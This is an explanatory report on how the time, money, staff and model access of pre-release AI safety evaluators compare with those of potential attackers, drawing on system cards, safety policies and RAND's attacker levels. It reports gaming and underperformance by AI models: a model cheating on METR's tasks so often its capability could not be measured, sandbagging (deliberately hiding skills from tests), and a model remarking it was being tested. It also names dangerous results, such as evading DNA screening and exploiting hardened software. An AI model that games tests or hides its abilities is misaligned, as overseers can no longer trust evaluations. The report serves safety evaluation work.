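# Resource differences between AI evaluators before release and attackers after it

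## Why the resources of testers and attackers matter

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. They look for severe harms, above all cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A pre-release evaluator is anyone who does this testing, whether the developer's own team, a contractor, a non-profit or a government institute. Evaluators' findings influence whether the company releases the model and with which safeguards.

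Developers have mostly justified release by pointing to what their models could not do. The reasoning, as described in the Transformer article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, is that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. Specialists call this an inability argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define it as the claim that "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". This definition sets safeguards aside, so a developer who says that filters and monitoring will stop misuse is making a different argument, about control. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, arguably contain inability arguments already.

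### A failed test and its hidden premise

Suppose four evaluators have a new model for ten working days. They want to know whether it could help an amateur break into a water utility's control network. They can't attack a real utility, so they build a practice network with similar weaknesses. They write prompts, connect the model to standard hacking tools and run it many times, but it never gets in. They report that the model lacks the capability, and the developer releases it, expecting attackers to fail too.

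The developer uses what the model did in the evaluators' tests to predict what it will do when other people use it. This inference assumes that the evaluators tried at least as hard, and at least as skillfully, as any attacker who matters. If a criminal group later spends six months on the same model, the evaluators' ten days of failed attempts may tell us rather little about how the group will fare.

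*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes in its standard inability argument the claim that the red team (the people who play the attacker) is "sufficiently competitive with users" at finding ways to cause harm. To defend that claim, the paper says, a developer has to work out who the malicious actors might be, what resources they are likely to have and how badly they want to succeed. Everyday practice is less rigorous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a workflow in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to complete the proxies. If it can't, everyone assumes that it is safe to deploy.

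Microsoft's safety framework requires that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave Microsoft 75% on this criterion and called for more detail on the resources the company assumes those actors have. This is a large omission because, without a figure for attackers' resources, nobody can check whether the evaluators matched them.

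Effort also matters before testing begins. A threat model describes who might use a model to cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. A route is one way the model could help with a particular harm. An attacker who knows the field better than the evaluators may find a route they never listed in their threat models. The evaluators' proxy tasks may also represent the real tasks poorly, so a model could fail on a practice network and still help an attacker with a real one by some other path.

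### Elicitation, uplift, thresholds and release

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can improve results greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skills on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory bug. Security researchers at Google then ran the same model in Project Naptime with new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and a procedure to follow. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so an evaluator who relied on the first result would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. This example covers one skill and one rather old model, and Barnett and Thiergart think that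 later models, trained to act as agents, may depend less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have complied. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers test a version that refuses nothing as well as the version the public will use. Developers need the results from the unrestricted version to judge whether the model is unable to carry out a harmful request.

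Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than they would without it, and uplift trials measure it by experiment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. Uplift depends on who is using the model. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a model uplifts a technical non-expert if it helps that person perform at least as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, but the same model might not help a professional at all.

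A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such policies as if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer must tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use. Most inability arguments are claims that a model is below some threshold. A cautious developer leaves a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold to allow for capability that the tests missed.

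If the claim is wrong, what happens next depends on how the developer released the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, or weights, on machines it controls. It can watch how people use the model, repair a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model altogether. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall them. Users can train the refusals out of it in private. The safety case for an open-weight release therefore depends almost entirely on the inability argument, because the safeguards that might have caught an error are gone. OpenAI made such an argument for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds.

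### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

For a given route, let T be the level of performance at which it becomes dangerous. Let E be the best performance the evaluators got from the model, A the best that any relevant attacker will get, and C the best that anyone could ever get. Neither E nor A can exceed C.

If E reaches T, then C does too, so a single success shows that the model has the capability. If E falls short of T, C could lie anywhere from E upwards. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Evaluators have no principled way to know that elicitation has reached its limit, and more training, better scaffolding or some new way of working with the model may turn failure into success. A model may also pick up a missing skill from material that a user gives it, so it is risky to infer safety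 from one weak component.

Even the lower bound needs careful interpretation. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set, and the model could perform considerably better in them.

No amount of testing effort would remove all doubt about what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, since a model able to conceal a skill can behave exactly like one that lacks it. On that argument, trying harder to elicit the skill does not help. Goemans and colleagues distinguish sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, from "prosaic underelicitation", where the evaluators didn't do enough to draw out its abilities. Differences in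 time, money and skill between testers and attackers matter mainly for prosaic underelicitation.

For misuse, though, a developer does not need to show that C is below T. It needs to show that A is. Barnett and Thiergart accept this: evaluators of misuse need only consider what humans can elicit, and can leave aside whatever else the system might do. Given that E is below T, the step still missing is

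A ≤ E.

That is the hidden premise in its shortest form. A safety margin m relaxes it to A ≤ E + m, with E + m still below T, so attackers can do somewhat better than the evaluators did without making the conclusion false.

Researchers disagree about how much reassurance the margin gives. Clymer and colleagues think that capability tests can make a strong case when the margin is large, and give GPT-2, a weak early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart hold that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. They seem to disagree mainly about whether anyone can say how large the margin has to be. That question hardly matters for GPT-2, but a model just short of the threshold has little margin, so the claim depends on how the evaluators' effort compares with the attacker's.

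### When evaluators must outperform attackers

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, across every route that malicious people could exploit. They think this is possible in principle, because evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the capability they fear, while the public gets neither. But this advantage ends if someone publishes or leaks the weights, because attackers are then on "essentially the same footing". The safety argument therefore depends partly on protecting the weights from theft.

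Whether evaluators can match attackers depends on who the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, who lack both resources and expertise, but doubt that evaluators can match states. They add that what the most capable states can do is classified, so evaluators can't easily find out how far behind they are. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rest on general reasoning about resources, not on any trial that pitted evaluators against attackers.

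In the evaluators' defence, Barnett and Thiergart themselves note that a state with its own experts may gain little from a model that does not significantly exceed human ability, and might find it easier to do the work directly. A well-resourced attacker therefore matters only if it has a reason to spend those resources on the model. This defence is weaker when a model offers something new or saves enough labour to make elicitation worthwhile. Even a model below human level could save that much labour by automating attacks on a large scale.

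The inability argument has already weakened. In February 2026, Zhang reports, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. A year earlier, several developers had begun to say that they could not rule out that new models had crossed thresholds, and added safeguards as a precaution. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, had told Transformer that inability arguments would soon fail, and for some models and some harms they have. Where developers no longer claim that a model cannot help novices, their remaining inability claims concern better-equipped attackers, whose resources evaluators are least sure of matching.

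### Where the two sides differ

"Resources" covers several things, and some of them favour the evaluator.

- Calendar time mostly favours attackers. Outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Attackers start at release and set their own deadline, and can use any elicitation technique that others publish in the meantime.
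- People. A small evaluation team may still outnumber and outclass a lone amateur. It will not outnumber a state agency.
- Money buys computing, and with it the repeated attempts that took GPT-4 Turbo from 71% to 100%. A large developer can probably outspend most criminals here, though a small non-profit may not.
- Domain knowledge can fall on either side. Evaluators can recruit virologists and professional hackers. A state, as Goemans and colleagues point out, may hold a private database of vulnerabilities on which to fine-tune a model, and no outside evaluator will have seen it.
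- Access to the model tends to favour evaluators, the developer's own above all, for as long as the weights stay private.
- Number of goals. Evaluators have to cover several kinds of harm and many routes to each. An attacker needs one route to work.
- Practice with the model. Evaluators meet a new system and have to learn its habits during the test, whereas a determined user may have worked with it for months.

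To compare the two sides, a reader needs an effort record and an attacker profile. The effort record lists the time, people, money, computing and access behind an evaluation result. The attacker profile states the assumptions about the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. The ten-day test of the water utility might be decent evidence about an amateur with an ordinary account on a closed model, but it is very weak evidence about a state that has the weights and a year to work with them. A reader could not tell from the test result alone which of these attackers the developer's claim was about.

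## Recording what the evaluators had: time, people, access and money

An effort record can fit on one page. To make one, a reader goes through the system card and any reports by outside evaluators, writes down what each group of testers had, and writes "blank" wherever the documents give no answer. Some evaluators make this easy. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, undertakes to publish the model configurations and the access window behind each assessment. It also undertakes to explain how any shortage affects its judgement of the risk. In this it follows AEF-1, a standard drawn up by an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. But the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so a reader needs to know what to look for:

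- The first and last day of access, the working days in between, and the time the evaluators had asked for or thought necessary.
- How many people tested the model, what they are expert in, and how many hours they spent with it.
- Attempts at each task, and any limit on running time or on tokens, the fragments of text by which developers meter a model's use.
- Which version they tested. Developers often lend out a checkpoint, a saved copy that may differ from the model they release. It may or may not have refusals trained into it and filters running around it.
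- Access, which covers caps on speed, a view of the model's reasoning and permission to fine-tune.
- Who paid for the staff and the computing, and who could change the report before publication.
- Anything the testers dropped or never tried.

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 records most of these details. The team had access to two checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026, a period of eight calendar days and six weekdays. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the testing. Three staff members with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory work in virology and microbiology spent about 22 hours conversing with the models. SecureBio asked each question on the written tests at least ten times and ran at least twenty repeats on a set of protein-design tasks. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the models' refusals.

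These details let readers compare the evaluators' time with a user's. Twenty-two hours among three people is about one working day each, and a user who spends an hour a day with the model will pass that total in just over three weeks. The filters were off, but both checkpoints still had their trained refusals. Because the models kept declining, SecureBio found it hard to establish the full extent of their knowledge in the specialist fields of two of its three experts. Some of the 22 hours therefore measured the models' willingness to help, and that time is weak evidence that the models were unable to help. SecureBio did not claim this, and concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained a critical concern.

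### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for OpenAI's newer model o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked sufficient resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which need custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

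Calendar days are a poor measure of effort when software can run thousands of tests at once. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that looks for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Apollo ran a single simulated task 10,000 times in that period, with another 20,000 runs as controls. Apollo did not think the low rates of misbehaviour it found were substantial evidence either way, because the model often remarked in its reasoning that someone was testing it and because the evaluation window was short. Apollo was studying the model's conduct, not its dangerous skills, but in both kinds of evaluation software can only repeat tests that somebody has already designed. People still need several days to design new ones, read the transcripts and investigate odd results.

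In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gave an account similar to that of the Financial Times. Some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one endpoint, the address through which their software reaches the model, and its usage cap was too low for them to finish large evaluations before release. The length of the access period may therefore greatly overstate how much testing they could do.

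In autumn 2026 Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. According to SecureBio's disclosure for Astra, the nonprofit agreed with OpenAI on five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment. It then received four business days, spread over six calendar days. That is at most a fifth of the 20 business days or more that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs.

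These accounts are not enough to establish a trend. They mostly concern OpenAI, several of the sources are anonymous, and testers have an interest in getting more time. Comparing six months for GPT-4 with four days for Astra also probably exaggerates the change, because the first figure seems to cover a whole testing programme and the second covers one contractor's share. The fairest comparison available is between SecureBio's two assessments for the same developer, which lasted six weekdays in April and four business days for Astra. That is a modest fall, and six weekdays was already well short of the standard.

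### Why evaluators get so little time

The developer sets the release date, so outside evaluators have only the time between when a model is nearly finished and that date. The Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Evaluators could start earlier on an unfinished checkpoint, but they would then be testing a different model from the one the public will use. A former OpenAI employee called that bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If OpenAI is right, starting early has little downside. To check this, a reader needs to know which checkpoint the testers had and what training came after it.

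Outside testing also depends on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he attributes short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a four-day window may get no access at all, and one who complains afterwards has to consider whether that will jeopardize access to the next model.

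METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that early access to models and some free computing when using the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Developers' rights over the published text also vary. METR (2026) needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. A reader should record any right of approval a developer had, because outsiders can't see what was removed during the approval process.

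Hard tests are also expensive. Recent models score so highly on routine hacking tests that evaluators need tougher ones, which use more computing. A client asked Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, to build a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. At those rates, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

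One frontier AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could hunt for new flaws on the open internet. The security company Irregular takes a more careful approach in its FrontierCyber tests, which have models look for flaws in current, off-the-shelf software and hardware in a sealed environment, with no planted flaw. This saves the price of buying a flaw but makes failures harder to interpret. Evaluators who buy a flaw know that there is something to find, whereas a model that fails against software with no known flaw may have lacked the skill or the time, or the software may have had no usable weakness.

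### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. The entries for version and access are unusually good. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that does not refuse, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning), and a guide to running it in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

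Yet METR could not get a firm result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model, tasks and budget were the same for both estimates, so an effort record for a model like this should also state how the testers scored attempts that broke the rules.

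SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the public summary of its own tests, describes several checkpoints, disabled filters and a railfree version. It doesn't give the testing dates, the number of experts or the hours they spent, and it refers readers to the full technical report for the methods. Someone with only the summary can't compare the time spent on this manual assessment with the 22 hours spent on GPT-5.5, and so can't judge whether the experts found more in the new model because it had more knowledge or because they looked for longer.

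The entry for version matters a great deal. One of SecureBio's tasks was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of companies that sell DNA. The launch candidate refused. The railfree version set a new record and evaded one commercial screening algorithm in the large majority of attempts, using a known method that SecureBio thought inconvenient in practice. An evaluator who had only the launch candidate would have recorded no success. The order of events also belongs in the record, because SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after the limited release, so those results could not have informed the decision to make it.

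### GPT-6 Astra

Several groups tested Astra before its release. The table draws on the system card's sections about each group's work, on Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and on NPR's report. "Blank" means none of these sources gives the fact.

| Tester and subject | Time | People | Attempts and computing | Version and access | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology | 4 business days over 6 calendar days | Blank | Blank | Checkpoints with and without refusals; filters off for capability tests | Reduced scope; what it dropped is blank |
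| Irregular, cyberattack | Blank | Blank | Blank | Sealed environment without public internet; refusals and filters blank | Blank |
| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | 3 days, 2 of them with high-throughput access | Blank | 30,000 runs of one task | Near-final checkpoint with visible reasoning | Blank |
| UK AI Security Institute, alignment and monitoring | "Limited"; number of days blank | Blank | About 500 runs in each of two versions of one test | Raw reasoning visible; exact checkpoint blank | Monitoring of the model during long tasks |
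| OpenAI's own experts, cyberattack | Runs of 29, 12 and up to 12 hours | Number blank | Up to 64 subagents at once; total runs and tokens blank | Standard Codex software with web access; refusals blank | Expert guidance, on purpose |

Nobody gives the number of testers, so a reader can't convert days into working hours or tell whether SecureBio's four days involved three virologists or ten. The UK institute's number of days is also missing, but that matters less because the institute named a test it could not complete and said that the short time had limited the depth of its analysis. The missing scope of SecureBio's testing matters more, because if no result appears for some route to a biological weapon, the reader can't tell whether SecureBio tried that route and found nothing or didn't test it.

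This matters because, in biology, OpenAI still relies on the claim that Astra lacks a dangerous capability. The company treats the model as able to help novices create known threats, and has safeguards for that. But it concluded that Astra does not reach its Critical threshold, which a model would meet by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Astra stayed below the indicative line on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this threshold.

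In one OpenAI test, Astra had to predict how well altered versions of a virus shell would package, and was scored on how closely its ranking matched laboratory results. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600; GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Astra had Python, web search and 5,000 labelled examples, but its container ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips normally used for machine learning. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include a time limit or a number of attempts. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether both models had reached the limit of their abilities or the conditions held them back, and the scores are close enough to the threshold for the answer to matter. OpenAI lists longer runs and further fine-tuning among the things that could bring out more capability than its tests did.

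The largest number in the card is OpenAI's estimate that one measured part of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. A thousand such chips would take a little over eight days to do that much work, and the figure leaves out the computing for the attacking models. These runs looked for jailbreaks, ways past the refusals and filters, so they are evidence about Astra's safeguards. Recording them under biological capability would overstate how much effort OpenAI spent testing that capability.

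OpenAI does not claim that Astra is incapable of cyberattacks, since it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which is evidence of capability however long the solutions took. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class, and Irregular adds that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. How strongly these failures suggest inability depends on the number of attempts. After ten independent failures, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred, the upper limit is about 3%. Irregular praises "the depth of evaluation we were able to conduct" but does not quantify it. It estimates that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no dollar figure, so readers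 can't work out which attackers could afford one.

OpenAI's own experts got further. They gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. It produced a working browser attack after 29 hours, though against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It successfully attacked the kernel within 12 hours. If the experts had capped each run at one day, they would have recorded a failure on the browser.

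Greater effort may explain why these experts saw Astra break hardened targets when Irregular did not. The targets may also have differed, or the two groups may have meant different things by "hardened". Because of Irregular's blank fields, readers cannot tell which explanation is right. OpenAI's runs also did not show the most that a skilled team could get from the model. OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do alone, so it forbade the experts to offer ideas or steer the research. The company notes that in ordinary work of this kind, a human researcher points the agent at promising code and redirects it when it reaches a dead end. An expert attacker would be free to do the same.

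## Setting the attacker's resources in a threat model

Even with a complete record of the evaluators' effort, a reader needs a description of the attacker to compare it with. Developers describe attackers in the safety policies that set their capability thresholds. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected what twelve developers' policies said about attackers as of 21 April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few of the descriptions are precise enough for an evaluator to use.

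### How developers describe attackers

Magic, which builds AI for programming, gives the most usable description. Its July 2024 policy describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing on trying to break critical infrastructure. Three months is about 65 working days, so evaluators can either test for that long or explain why a shorter test is good enough. They can also compare their own computing costs with the $1 million. However, Magic doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the target or what equipment the attacker has. The policy's test is whether the attack has a "substantial chance" of success, but Magic doesn't give a number for that chance.

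Several other developers specify only the attacker's education. Amazon assumes a cyberattacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking operations. Microsoft distinguishes people with a scientific or technical education from experts with a doctorate in a related field. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Evaluators can use these descriptions to decide whom to recruit for an uplift trial, but not how long to run it or how much to spend.

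Most of the remaining descriptions label the attacker without giving a figure. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and "well-resourced state actors", Meta to "a group with extensive resources", and Anthropic to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A "well-resourced" attacker could have $50,000 or $50 million, so an evaluator who spent $200,000 on elicitation can't tell whether such an attacker could spend more. For cyberattacks, Meta describes the work instead, and is concerned with discoveries that would take teams of human experts a month or more. That helps evaluators choose tasks of the right difficulty, but they still don't know how much effort an attacker would put into eliciting the model's capabilities.

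Zhang found no description of an attacker in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, and none for cyberattacks in Anthropic's. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such description, although they can't withdraw a model if they misjudge who will use it.

Companies revise these policies. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing the framework Zhang had quoted from. Companies may also know more about attackers than they publish. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its threat scenarios on exercises with internal and outside experts, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions structured processes for developing threat models. Those exercises may well have produced detailed descriptions of attackers, but outsiders can't compare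 an evaluation with a description that hasn't been published.

### The matching rule

Several developers have adopted some version of a matching rule, under which evaluators should put as many resources into elicitation as the attacker could. Evaluators who follow this rule satisfy the premise A ≤ E.

Microsoft wants elicitation resources "extrapolated out" to those of the relevant actors, which seems to let evaluators use fewer resources than an attacker and estimate the effect of the rest. This may be the only option against a well-resourced attacker, but the conclusion then depends on the estimate as well as the test. OpenAI instead aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusting for how much access it expects them to have, which commits it to considering the stronger attackers in the range. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*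 quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, so by the company's own account, a test that matches attackers' elicitation at release may not match it later.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) formally commits developers that sign it to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This commitment is in the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers also agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in actual use. The state-of-the-art requirement matters most when the expected attacker is weak, because a developer that worries only about amateurs must still test with state-of-the-art techniques.

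A separate appendix covers the evaluators' own resources:

- Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. A doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work would count as evidence.
- They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they should also see its chain of thought and internal activations.
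- The computing budget should cover long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Engineers should be available to find software bugs and refusals that might lower the scores.
- As for time, the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods.

Independent outside evaluators should get adequate resources on the same terms. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

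Twenty business days is also the figure in AEF-1, but a developer could grant all 20 and still break the matching rule. The Code ties the length of the test to the risk, the method and the method's novelty, and does not mention how long the attacker has. If the relevant attacker has six months, a 20-day test meets the matching rule only if the evaluators make up the difference with more people, more computing or better access.

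The Code quantifies the resources of one type of attacker. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. But that definition describes people breaking into an organisation, and the appendix on elicitation doesn't use it. A signatory therefore has to decide which attacker to assume for the matching rule, and assuming a weak one makes the rule easy to satisfy.

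The Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

### RAND's five levels

The Code's ten professionals closely resemble an attacker described in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. To help AI companies protect their weights from theft, the report defines five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level sets an upper limit on what an operation could involve.

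| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Approximate working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 40 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 160 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 6,800 |
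| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | 200,000 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | 6 million |

RAND does not give hours, so the last column is based on a 40-hour week and a 50-week year, with "several days" taken as five days, "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as 17 weeks and "years" as three years. Different assumptions would change the figures, but not by enough to close the gaps between levels.

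One evaluator working eight hours a day for 20 business days works 160 hours, about as many as an OC2 professional. A developer would need 43 evaluators to match the 6,800 hours of an OC3 group in the same period, and 1,250 to match OC4. Evaluators can replace some of this labour with computing or better access to the model, but a developer that claims to have matched a criminal syndicate in a month should explain how.

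An attacker's strength depends on equipment, state support and access as well as hours. RAND's outside attackers start with their own equipment from OC2 upwards, and those at OC4 and OC5 can also draw on a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to the company's systems. An evaluator would need the same access to match an insider, however many hours they spent.

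RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and access into a single scale, and that its levels are thresholds on a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so an attacker with $100,000 doesn't clearly belong at any level. Magic's student also doesn't fit a single level, because the student works alone, like an OC1 or OC2 attacker, but has the money and time of an OC3 group.

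The scale is also designed for attackers who want to steal files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, applies the same five definitions to the theft of AI techniques, where they still fit well. But they fit a biological attack poorly, because ten information-security professionals may know nothing about virology. For misuse of a model, an evaluator can use RAND's figures for people, time and money but has to add what the attackers know about the harm they intend.

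### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang rates six attributes separately, so an attacker can be rated strong in one and weak in another. Five of the attributes have five tiers each, and infrastructure has four. The table paraphrases the tiers, from weakest to strongest.

| Attribute | Tiers |
|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 1: prompts a model through existing interfaces. 2: runs and controls a model independently. 3: builds tools and automated workflows around it. 4: alters its weights. 5: invents methods that nobody thought possible. |
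| Knowledge of the field | 1: none. 2: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. 3: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach. 4: carries out the work and solves problems independently. 5: has intuitive mastery and innovates. |
| Organisation | 1: one person or up to four, all doing everything. 2: about four to twelve with an informal leader. 3: 12 to 30 with defined roles. 4: 30 to 100 under central command. 5: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members. |
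| Infrastructure | 1: what anyone can get. 2: restricted resources, such as a university laboratory. 3: purpose-built facilities under the attacker's own control. 4: large facilities that can support long operations. |
| Money | 1: under $1,000. 2: $1,000 to $50,000. 3: $50,000 to $1 million. 4: $1 million to $10 million. 5: over $10 million. |
| Time, including preparation | 1: under a day. 2: a day to a week. 3: a week to a month. 4: one to six months. 5: over six months. |

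Zhang drew the tiers for money and time from records of past attackers. The full scheme allows 12,500 combinations, so a developer has to choose a few that matter for each route. A profile can also cover a range, such as everyone who has up to a month, when the developer is unsure how patient an attacker would be.

Each attribute affects the design of the test. Skill with AI determines the elicitation methods. Prompts may be enough for the lowest tier, but evaluators imitating the fourth tier should fine-tune the model. If the attacker already knows how to do some steps, evaluators can supply those steps so that the model doesn't fail at something the attacker could do without it. To imitate a larger organisation, several testers should divide the work and return to it over many sessions. Infrastructure determines which software and laboratory equipment testers may use. If the attacker has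 a longer time horizon, testers need time to get used to the setup before the measurement starts, because a real attacker would already be used to it.

An attacker's budget affects how many attempts they can make. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and 87% with a hundred. Zhang points out that many policies give no basis for choosing between pass@5 and pass@100. The same model could look safe at pass@5 and dangerous at pass@100, so evaluators have to choose k based on the attacker profile.

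Zhang wants developers to complete the profile before they test, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial in advance. Otherwise, a developer could look at its results and then choose an attacker whom its evaluators happened to match. Zhang also suggests that independent auditors compare each evaluation with the published profile, and that a public registry store both. Developers could still disagree about which attackers to fear, but readers could see when two companies had measured uplift for different attackers.

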